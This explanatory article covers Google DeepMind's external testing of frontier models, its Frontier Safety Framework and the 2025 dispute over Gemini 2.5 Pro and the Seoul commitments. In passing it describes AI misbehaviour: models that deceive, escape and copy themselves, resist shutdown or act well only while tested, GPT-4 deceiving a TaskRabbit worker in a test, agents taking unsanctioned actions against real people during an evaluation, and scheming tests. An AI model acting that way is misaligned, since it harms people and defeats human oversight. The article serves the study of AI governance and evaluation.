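# Google DeepMind on outside testing of its AI models, and the 2025 dispute over its Seoul commitments

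## What is external evaluation, and what did DeepMind's researchers ask for in 2023?

External evaluation is the testing of an AI model by people outside the company that built it. The testers may work for a government body, a private firm or a university, and they mostly want to know whether the model could help someone cause serious harm or cause it on its own. Companies test their own models for the same things, but a company that finds a danger may have to delay a release, which gives others a reason to want independent testing.

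Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes its Gemini models. Google created it in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, founded in 2010, with the Brain team from Google Research, as DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2023), told staff. He ran the merged laboratory until August 2026. He then became its chair and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*.

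The Gemini models are frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. One such model can write code, answer chemistry questions and draft letters, so its dangers are hard to infer from its intended use, and someone has to test for them. A dangerous capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. In early 2026, for example, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) placed seven language models in two purpose-built computer networks and measured how well each could carry out a long, multi-step cyberattack.

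The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The institute says it has more than a hundred technical staff and that companies give it access to leading models before release. It moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

The public usually learns about safety testing from a model card, a document in which the developer describes a model and summarises its safety tests. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Because the developer writes the card, readers learn of an outside test only if the developer mentions it or the tester publishes separately.

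### The 2023 paper

A month after the merger, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed that developers test for the worst harms at every stage of making a model, and that outsiders run some of those tests. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, including the lead author, Toby Shevlane. Three worked at Google's rivals, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The rest came from universities and from non-profits such as the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its wider release. One of the OpenAI authors, Jade Leung, has since become vice-chair of UK AISI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The paper is a research position and did not commit any company to anything. Google published its own rules on severe risks, the Frontier Safety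 Framework, a year later.

The paper used "extreme" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states. It cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Very few existing tests covered such risks, and most measured things like bias, toxicity and truthfulness.

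The researchers wanted two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations establish what a model can do. The paper lists nine abilities to look for, including cyberattack, deception, help with acquiring weapons, and "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes its computer system and runs copies of itself elsewhere. Alignment evaluations establish what a model is inclined to do, including whether it pursues goals that nobody gave it or resists being shut down.

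Of the two, alignment is much harder to test. If a model writes that it has no objection to being shut down, that is very little evidence of how it would act given a real chance to prevent it. Worse, a model that recognises a test could behave well only while the test lasts. The researchers therefore wanted evaluators to eventually examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

They also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it is misaligned. A model that behaves well in testing still counts as highly dangerous, but that behaviour, together with very strong controls against misuse, can help the developer argue that it is safe to release.

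### Who does the testing

Shevlane and colleagues name three kinds of evaluation: the developer's own tests, research by outsiders the developer gives access to, and audits by an independent body.

The researchers write that "there is no substitute for internal model evaluation", because the developer's researchers know how the model was made and have deeper access to it than anyone working through an interface. They can also test a partly trained model, which outsiders rarely see. But the paper's researchers did not want to leave evaluation to the people building the model, so they suggested a separate safety evaluation team that reports directly to the company's leadership.

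Outside researchers bring questions that the company did not think to ask. They may do exploratory work or red teaming, in which they deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Auditors have a narrower job. They judge, or help judge, whether a model is safe to release or even to train. The 2023 paper gives few reasons to value an outsider's judgement. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) give some in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Outsiders, they argue, can expose a company's blind spots, have no clear conflict of interest, and can repeat a test if they have stable access to the model, so that the company cannot report only its best runs.

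The "no substitute" argument shows that internal testing is necessary, which hardly anyone disputes, but not that it is enough. Half of the argument also depends on outsiders having worse access than staff, which is a company's choice and could change. The more practical obstacle in 2023 was a shortage of auditors, and the paper twice calls the field under-developed.

### Structured access

Outsiders can test only what a company lets them reach, and a company has good reason not to hand over files that anyone could copy. The paper's solution comes from Shevlane's earlier work at Oxford. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) described letting people use a model under controlled conditions, usually through an online interface, while the model itself stays on the developer's computers. He compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building. Some controls limit who may use the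 model and for what. Others stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own version of it.

His main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could query but not download. OpenAI could watch for misuse, cut off anyone who broke its rules and withdraw an ability that turned out to be harmful. A developer loses these controls when it publishes a model for download.

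Shevlane had mostly ordinary users in mind, and safety testers need more access than they do. He proposed that a researcher could send the developer a program for analysing the model's internals, and the developer would run it and return the results. Trusted researchers could instead get deeper access if they agreed to keep certain details confidential. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane added that developers could show outsiders saved versions of a model from earlier in its training. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager later turned the idea into a standard for safety research, under which developers give outsiders the minimum access their work requires.

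Shevlane himself raised the objection that all this leaves power with the developer. He replied that governments could require a minimum level of access for outside researchers, and that a neutral third party could take over some of the decisions. Without such a rule, the company being tested sets the terms, which have often been poor. Charnock and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators still tended to get limited access, little information and days rather than weeks for testing. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

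Charnock and colleagues also distinguish between depths of access. A tester with "black-box" access can send in questions and read the answers, while one with "white-box" access can also examine the model's internals and retrain it. A reader who knows only that an outsider tested a model can't tell which kind of access the tester had, or whether the tester saw only the finished product, safety filters included, after its release.

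### One model, from training to release

Under the workflow in the 2023 paper, a company planning to train a model much larger than its last would first test earlier and smaller models for warning signs and try to forecast how the new one will score. The forecast can fail, since some abilities appear only at larger scale. If the signs are bad, the company should delay the training run, so the researchers advise against promising customers or investors a release date. "In mature governance regimes", they write, a risky training run could require approval from an external auditor or a regulator before it starts. They were describing a possible future system and did not ask companies to seek such approval in 2023.

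During training, staff test the model at regular intervals. If it turns out to be good at deceiving people, they can investigate why, change the data or the method, or settle for a weaker model. But a company that adjusts a model until it passes a test may end up with one that has learned to pass and is otherwise no safer. The researchers compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal and suggest that developers and auditors hold some tests back. A company cannot train its model on a test it has never seen, which is one of the paper's better arguments for outside evaluation, although the researchers give it little emphasis.

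A workflow diagram in *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), DeepMind's post announcing the paper, places the first tests by outside researchers and auditors after training and before release. Because testing takes time, the paper suggests that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum period for it, including a minimum period of access for outsiders. The paper does not specify a number of days.

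Testing a model can itself cause harm. When the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4, it used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. The 2023 paper warned that a badly run test of self-proliferation could lead to a model actually proliferating. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that, during one of its routine cyber evaluations, AI agents had taken sustained and unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

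The company then writes a risk assessment, which says whether the model is safe to release and with what safeguards. The paper proposes that the company share this document before release, either with auditors, researchers and regulators or with the public, and invite criticism. It also gives reasons to withhold some information. Results can draw attention to a new kind of weapon, and test questions or prompting techniques can help a bad actor draw the same abilities out of another model. News of a strong model might also push competitors to rush their own releases and neglect safety. The paper outlines a possible policy for reports between developers. A developer would promptly tell the others about unexpected or important alignment problems, usually with only a broad outline of how it trained the model. It would also report when a model had passed some high threshold for dangerous capabilities,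 but wait until deployment to share more. A company could fairly cite the paper to defend withholding detailed results on dangerous capabilities. It would find it harder to cite the paper to justify not saying whether an outside test took place, since disclosing that creates none of these hazards.

A model can pass its evaluations and still be risky. The paper warns of overtrust, in which a company releases such a model because it passed. Testers can also miss abilities. GPT-3, for example, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better when prompted to reason step by step.

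The paper says that deployment "means making the model available for use", whether in a product or through an interface for software developers. This definition makes no exception for previews or small audiences, which matters for the later dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper favours a gradual release, in which the company starts small and widens access as evidence of safety accumulates, because nobody can foresee everything that users will do with a model. Early, small-scale deployment and external evaluation are both supposed to supply some of that evidence, but the paper does not say which step of a gradual release has to wait for external evaluation. The most natural reading is the first step, because after it the model is already deployed under the paper's own definition.

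Testing continues after release. The company monitors how people use the model, designs new tests based on what it finds, and may repeat the whole process for a heavily updated model. If it turns out that the company could have recognised that a model was unsafe to release, an external audit could examine the decision to release it. The researchers add that a model might need testing even before the company uses it internally, for example as a coding assistant.

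### The recommendations

The paper closes with advice to companies and governments, worded rather differently for each. It says frontier developers "should" invest in research on these evaluations, write internal policies for conducting, reporting and responding to them, support outside work by giving access to their models, and educate policymakers.

Policymakers "should consider" building the wider system, and the authors list four things that they "could" do:

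- track dangerous capabilities and progress on alignment at the frontier, possibly through a formal reporting process;
- invest in external safety evaluation, and create venues where developers, academics and officials can discuss it;
- mandate external audits for highly capable general-purpose systems, covering both the models and the developers' own risk assessments;
- write evaluations for extreme risk into the regulation of deployment, and make clear that models posing such risks should not be deployed.

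The authors suggest mandatory audits, the strongest form of outside scrutiny in the paper, to governments. They ask less of companies. A developer could meet their request by letting academics study its models, without ever submitting a release to an auditor. Any firmer duty would have to come from legislation or from voluntary promises by the companies.

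## What have Google's public promises and its own rules said about outsiders?

Google made its main voluntary promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a year after the 2023 paper. The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, during an AI summit in Seoul, that sixteen organisations had agreed to the commitments. Google signed alongside most of its main competitors, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and more organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four days before the announcement, Google published the first version of its own rules on severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). Neither document plainly obliges Google to let outsiders test every frontier model before release, although the Seoul commitments come closer.

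### The Seoul commitments

AGORA's archive copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. In the preamble, the companies promise to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. This is the only deadline in the document, and Google had already met it.

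The companies also "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices", including "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats. This is the clearest reference to outside testing in the commitments, because it is not qualified by "as appropriate". It is still loose, because the companies did not say that outsiders would test every model, or that they would do so before release. Another of the practices is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations", and the uses for which a model is and is not suitable, but this does not cover who tested the model.

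Much of this list repeats pledges that Google and six other American companies made to President Biden in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) committed them to publishing reports, including the safety evaluations they had conducted, "for all new significant model public releases within scope". The scope covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that the pledges did not specify who would audit the companies.

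Under Paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, companies "will" assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage, including before deployment, but they do the assessing themselves. The wording on outsiders is weaker, stating that risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". The examples given are evaluations by independent evaluators, the company's home government, and other bodies that its government deems appropriate. Nothing in the paragraph obliges a company to commission outside evaluations, so there may be no outside results to consider. It is also unclear who judges what is appropriate, so in practice the company does.

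"Home government" means the government of the country where the signatory has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, even though Google DeepMind's main office is in London. UK AISI can therefore test a Gemini model as an independent evaluator, or as a body that the American government deems appropriate, but the commitments give it no special claim on Google.

Under paragraph VII, the companies promise "public transparency" on how they carry out paragraphs I to VI. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Commercial sensitivity alone therefore does not justify withholding information, because the company also has to weigh the harm to itself against the benefit to society. The company makes that judgment itself, and no one reviews it. The company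 "should still share" the withheld details with trusted actors, including its home government, "as appropriate".

Paragraph VIII deals with outsiders most directly. In it, companies promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of their models, judging whether their safety framework is adequate, and checking whether they follow it. The words "if at all" mean that a company doesn't have to involve outsiders, but it must tell the public if it doesn't. The wording could be read as requiring an explanation for each model or only a general description of the company's practice.

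The commitments also leave several practical matters open:

- They set no deadline for reporting on a new model, so a company that publishes weeks after release can argue that it has kept its word.
- They do not require companies to name their outside testers.
- They do not define deployment, which leaves room for argument about previews and experimental releases.
- They have no enforcement. No body rules on complaints, and a company that breaks a promise faces only criticism.

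The companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided that they publicly explain the change and their reasons for it.

### Google's own rules, step by step

Under the commitments, each company chooses its own methods and describes them in its safety framework. The non-profit evaluator METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, the year before the Seoul summit, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and companies began adopting them that September. When Google published the second edition of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) called the Seoul commitments "an important step" towards a collective effort on safety.

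The current edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. One of its core components is that Google will involve external parties "where required or appropriate". This wording allows for legal duties and otherwise lets Google decide when to involve them. The framework then divides risk management into five steps.

The first is risk identification, in which Google works out how its models could cause serious harm. Its staff draw on "internal expertise and relevant external research", so outsiders can contribute by publishing useful research. Google has chosen four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and a combined area covering AI research and misalignment. It isn't required to consult anyone outside the company about that choice.

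Google has set at least one Critical Capability Level (CCL) in each of these areas. A CCL is a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. For example, a model reaches the CBRN level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.1 added two Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower and cover harm that is "significant but not severe". One is for CBRN weapons, and the other is for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google cannot rule out that they would seriously undermine human control.

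The next step is the inherent risk assessment, which measures how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. Google runs dangerous capability evaluations, which it calls "early warning evaluations", to see how close the model is to a CCL. Its testers try to give the model the tools and computing power that other people would give it, so that they don't underestimate its abilities. Google also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each CCL. A model that crosses the threshold might reach the CCL before Google's next full assessment.

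At this stage Google also reviews external evaluations "as appropriate". It says it "may engage relevant external actors, including governments", but only "where appropriate", and that it will involve outside experts "as needed" for the tracked levels. None of this obliges Google to have outsiders test a model. Google could meet the commitment to review external evaluations by reading results that someone else had published.

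For AI research, outsiders would have trouble repeating Google's assessment even if Google invited them. One CCL in this area applies to a model that has already been used to speed up AI progress substantially. To judge whether a model has reached this level, Google may rely on information about its own rate of progress, which outsiders can't normally see.

The third step is risk mitigation. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, "involving internal and external experts as needed". Google decides whether experts are needed, and an expert could advise without ever using the model, for example on how difficult it is to make a pathogen. The plan normally includes security measures, which make the model's files harder to steal or tamper with, and deployment measures, which make the released model harder to misuse, for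 instance by training it to refuse certain requests or by monitoring accounts. Google lists bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, among the possible measures, but does not promise one for any particular model.

Google then assesses the residual risk, the danger that remains with safeguards in place. It tests the safeguards, partly through red teaming, and considers how likely people are to get around them. If the model has reached a CCL, Google also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google does not mention outside testers or reviewers when describing this step.

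The last step is deciding whether to accept the risk. If a model has reached none of the levels, the framework treats its risk as acceptable. If it has reached one, Google may release it only after "the appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable. In making that judgment, Google may consider whether other companies already offer similarly capable models with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less risk. This approval is one of the framework's firmest requirements, and it is entirely internal. Google describes legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems, but gives no outsider a vote or a right to see the evidence.

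An outside check would probably be most useful at the second step. If Google's own tests miss an ability and wrongly place a model below every level, the later steps that depend on reaching a level never begin. Google's rules give outsiders a possible role at the second step, but the company can complete all five steps using only its own tests, the first of the three sources of evaluation in the 2023 paper.

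### Releases, exemptions and telling governments

Version 3.1 defines external deployment as any release of a model "to entities outside of Google", from a private trial to a general launch. That includes a public preview, whatever Google calls it. The Seoul commitments leave the term undefined. Under version 3.1, Google must carry out a full capability assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model.

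Google may skip the full assessment for "low-risk external deployments", which are small, private releases to particular groups or organisations, such as "a small number of trusted testers". This exemption applies if Google's governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable, even assuming that the model has reached a CCL. An exemption of this kind is useful for external evaluation, because giving an evaluator early access is itself a release outside Google, and Google would otherwise have to finish its own assessment first. The exemption could also cover a private trial with a few business customers, but it does not cover a preview open to the public.

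The rules leave a larger gap for updated models. Google treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. A new version gets a full assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and Google believes this could undermine its case for accepting the risk. Google makes both judgements, and outsiders have no stated role in either.

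The condition for informing governments is narrow. Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities if it concludes that a model has reached a CCL and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Even then, it does so only where sharing would help make frontier AI safe, and subject to confidentiality. The information may include test results and plans for safeguards. If Google judges that its safeguards have dealt with the danger, the condition is not met, so Google normally has no reason under this rule to tell a government about a model that passes through all five steps. Paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments is broader because it calls for companies to share withheld details with trusted actors as appropriate, whether or not a model is dangerous.

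In the framework's section on disclosure, Google does not promise to publish test results or to say whether outsiders were involved. Google does publish safety reports and model cards, according to Google DeepMind's web page *Frontier safety*. Anyone arguing that Google must publish them has to rely on the Seoul commitments, the White House pledge or the law.

### How the wording changed

Google has published four editions in under two years. In all of them it decides whether to involve outsiders, but the details have changed.

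| Version | Wording on outsiders | Condition for releasing a model that reaches a CCL |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (17 May 2024) | Involve external parties "where appropriate"; "explore" a role for independent third parties | Suitable safeguards must be in place |
| 2.0 (4 February 2025) | "We may use additional external evaluators" if Google needs their expertise | An internal body must approve the safety case before "general availability" |
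| 3.0 (22 September 2025) | Review external evaluations "as appropriate" | An internal body must approve the safety case before any external deployment |
| 3.1 (17 April 2026) | As in 3.0, with outside experts "as needed" for the new tracked levels | An internal body must accept the remaining risk, including the safety case, before any external deployment |

The first edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was openly provisional. Google wrote that it would "explore how to appropriately involve independent third parties" in assessing and reducing risk, and it was considering whether to alert outside bodies when a model reached an evaluation threshold, an early warning before a critical capability level (CCL). The rule it later adopted on alerting governments applies much further along, once a model has reached a CCL and the danger is unmitigated.

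Version 1.0 also had a rough timetable for testing. Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in data and methods, and after every three months of fine-tuning. An outsider with the right information could have checked whether Google kept to this timetable. In version 2.0, Google replaced it with an intention to test its most powerful models "regularly".

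Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. It no longer listed exploring a role for third parties as future work. Instead, it included the most specific sentence on outside testing in any edition, which said Google "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs their expertise for "an additional signal" about how close a model is to a CCL. This allows outside testing but doesn't require it, and treats it as a supplement to Google's own. Google also thanked UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research and others for their input on the document. Giving such input is a form of outside involvement, which paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments mentions, but it is different from testing the models.

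Version 2.0 required internal approval of a safety case only before "general availability", which Google defined as a public release "intended for production use" and without significant restrictions on users or uses. If a model had reached a CCL, Google could therefore still have offered the public an experimental version before approving the safety case.

Google closed this gap in version 3.0, released in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the edition as a refinement of how the company assesses risk. The revised *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025) requires internal approval before any external deployment. Google also began to require a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, whether or not the model turned out to be dangerous. However, the text became vaguer about outsiders.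 Google removed the sentence about using external evaluators, and external evaluations became one of several things that it reviews "as appropriate". Google also removed the names of the internal councils that approved response plans under version 2.0, such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council.

Version 3.1 introduced the exemption for small private releases. It also added the second condition for reassessing an updated model, which is that Google must believe the improvement could undermine its case for accepting the risk. The change log covers these additions only under "more detail on our risk management process" and gives no reason for them. That fits poorly with the Seoul promise to explain changes of approach publicly, though both are minor compared with the new tracked levels and stronger security measures, which the log does list.

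Version 3.1 still appears to be current. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that it was the newest edition on Google DeepMind's list on 23 September 2026. The contents of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) show that in October Google assessed its newest flagship model against both the CCLs and the tracked levels.

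### Criticism, and Google's reasons for flexibility

A member of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, reviewed the edition in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer considers it a meaningful improvement, mainly because the tracked levels make Google start managing a risk before it becomes severe. The reviewer also welcomes the stronger protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, and recommends that other companies consider similar lower thresholds.

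The reviewer finds external accountability "still limited". Google says it will bring in outside experts as needed, but not when or how, what role they would play or what information they would receive. Anthropic, by contrast, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. The reviewer also criticizes the new section on governance, which does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. This makes the first complaint more serious, because if outsiders have no guaranteed role, the public has to rely on Google's internal process, about which Google has published very little.

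Google gives several reasons for keeping its rules flexible. It describes the framework as the product of "early and evolving research" and expects to revise it substantially. It argues that assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing. It also says safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation", and that it cannot always know in advance which ones will suit models more powerful than today's. Finally, it argues that some safeguards do society much less good if only one company adopts them, because a similarly dangerous model could still leak from a competitor.

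These are reasonable arguments for not fixing every safeguard years ahead, but much weaker ones for leaving outside testing to Google's discretion. If assessments are partly subjective, a second opinion from someone with no stake in the release becomes more valuable. An outside test can also reveal a danger in a Gemini model whether or not Google's competitors submit to one. The argument about competitors is stronger when applied to delays, because a company that waits several weeks for outside testers may lose customers to one that does not, but Google does not make that argument in the framework. Google could also address much of the GovAI reviewer's complaint without accepting a fixed delay, by stating which findings would lead it to call in outsiders and what access they would get.

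## Did the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro break the Seoul commitments?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Five months later, a group of British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Their case is strongest on paragraph VIII, because Google did not tell the public for those five months whether any government had tested the model. Their case is weaker on the late safety report, because the commitments set no deadline. It is also weaker on outside testing before release, because companies have to consider outside tests only "as appropriate".

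### The release and the documents that followed

Google labelled the March version "experimental", but promoted it as its most capable model yet and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days Google offered the model to all of Gemini's free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME's report of 29 August 2025.

Journalists soon asked for the safety report. On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn (2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*) that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release, and mentioned "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Assurance evaluations are tests by Google staff outside the team that built the model. Nolan and Kahn also asked whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model. Google did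 not answer, although it had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models.

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch why the report was missing. TIME later recounted that she called the release experimental, meaning that Google was making the model available in a limited way to collect feedback. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card describing them when it launched the production version.

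In the end Google published its first card sooner than that, while the model was still a "preview". Further details came out in stages:

| Date (2025) | Days after release | What Google published | What Google disclosed about outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | 22 | A short model card | Nothing |
| 28 April | 34 | A 17-page model card with results on severe risks | That it used "third party external testers", without names |
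| 9 May | 45 | An update covering a new version of the model, dated 6 May | No names |
| Late June | About 90 | A technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models | The testers' access, methods and main findings, without names |
| 29 August | 157 | A statement to TIME | UK AISI and three other testers, by name |

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has a cover and seven numbered pages. It lists tests under Google's Frontier Safety Framework among the evaluations the company had run, but gives no results from them. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suspected that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had decided to hold back the results until the full launch. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported his criticism and Google's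 response that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

### What the tests found

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, updated on 9 May 2025, reported that the model had reached none of the company's Critical Capability Levels. But it had crossed the alert threshold for one of them, Cyber Uplift Level 1, which describes a model that cuts the cost of high-impact cyberattacks to a tenth or less. The March version solved four of 12 hacking challenges set at the level of an experienced professional. Google thought a revised model might reach the level within the next few months, so it planned to test more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

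The other results were less worrying. The model gave detailed technical answers about biological, radiological and nuclear topics, but could not consistently help someone through the hardest steps towards a weapon. It passed two of five tests of stealth and two of 11 tests of whether it understood its own situation and could exploit it.

The outside testers reached broadly similar conclusions, according to the technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). In one exercise, experts in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers planning a mission with the model's help, and the testers graded the plans for feasibility. The model's answers were often accurate, but the steps were too general to help an attacker much. Another group found that the model was about as capable of scheming, or covertly pursuing goals of its own, as other models the group had evaluated. The cybersecurity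 testers found the model markedly more capable than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

These findings suggest that the release did not put the public in serious danger. They do not settle whether Google kept its promises to assess risks and disclose how it did so. The public first read about the model's progress in hacking on 28 April, more than a month after the model became publicly available.

### The letter and Google's reply

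The campaign group PauseAI UK published its open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), on 29 August 2025. The letter lists 63 signatories, including members of both houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights, both signed it. TIME and Fortune counted 60 signatories, but *One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026), by the group's director, also gives 63.

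The signatories asked Google to:

- define deployment so that any model the public can use counts as deployed;
- publish a specific timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models;
- state, for each release, which government agencies and other outsiders are testing the model, and exactly when.

The letter is a little unfair to Google on the facts. It mentions only a "minimal" model card published a month after release. Google published a short card after 22 days and a 17-page version after 34, and by August it had also published its technical report, with a section on external testing. The letter also joins two separate sentences from paragraph I of the commitments, which makes Google appear to have promised tests "before deploying" with input from outside evaluators. The words "before deploying" come from the sentence about the company's own risk assessment, and the sentence about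 outside evaluations does not mention timing.

Google denied the charge. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models undergo checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the outside experts who had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it said that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, quoted much the same statement, in which Google also defended its testing and reporting as transparent. (Both articles date the Seoul summit to February 2024. It took place in May.)

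Other companies had similar lapses. By the time of the letter, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that his group was also concerned about other apparent violations, but had focused on Google because Google DeepMind was nearby in London.

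### Was an "experimental" model deployed?

Google's explanation in April depended on treating an experimental release as less than a full launch. Its framework at the time already distinguished "general availability" from earlier stages of release, and the Seoul commitments do not define deployment.

The distinction is still hard to apply to this release. The 2023 paper's definition of deployment has no exception for experiments, and a release to hundreds of millions of people is not limited in any ordinary sense. When Google offered the model to free users, it wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". On these facts, the parliamentarians were right to argue that a system anyone on the internet can use has been deployed "in every meaningful sense".

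Google's plan for Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is an example of a limited release. Google said it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and expert advice, and would give Deep Think to trusted testers before making it widely available, SecurityBrief reported.

The model stayed the same when Google changed its label from "experimental" to "preview" in April. In a footnote to the May card, Google said that the model it had previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" would now appear as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The card of 16 April therefore described the model that people had been using for three weeks. If Google had finished its tests by 25 March, as it said, it could have published at least a short summary that day.

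### Did Google publish its safety report too late?

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of paragraph I by publishing the first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro almost a month after the model's release. Paragraph I is an odd basis for this charge, because it covers risk assessment and does not mention publication. The charge better fits the commitments to report a model's capabilities publicly (in the preamble) and to be transparent about risk assessment (in paragraph VII).

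After the letter appeared, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, pointed out in an online exchange that neither of those promises has a deadline. He thought the same was true of the 2023 White House pledge. He also argued that Google was at worst the third-best company at publishing test results, with Meta and xAI far behind. He considered public release a poor moment to focus on because he thought most of the risk comes from companies using models internally.

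An unidentified defender of the letter replied that Google had given UK AISI no access before release, and pointed Stein-Perlman to PauseAI's argument about paragraph VIII. Stein-Perlman apologised for criticising the letter without reading everything and agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5. He added that perhaps he didn't care much about these particular commitments. He did not concede this because of the late report, so his original point about deadlines still stands.

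Another participant argued more convincingly that when a company promises to report a model's abilities, people will naturally assume it will do so in time for the report to be useful, and that a company that means something else should say so. This is a fair account of what the public could expect, and it supports the complaint about the spirit of the commitments, but the commitments themselves set no deadline.

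There is also a case against requiring a full report on release day, because safety staff might rush their tests to meet the deadline. Someone in the exchange suggested allowing a month. Google's short card would have met that limit, but the version with results on severe risks would have missed it by a few days. OpenAI was faster that spring. It released its o3 and o4-mini models on 16 April, the day Google published its first card, and had published a safety report on them by the next day.

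### Did outsiders test the model before release?

Google says it tested the model internally before release, as paragraph I requires, and nothing published contradicts this. It has been less clear about when it ran its dangerous capability evaluations on the new model. In the May card, Google wrote that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. It may therefore have relied partly on the older model's results when it decided to release the new one.

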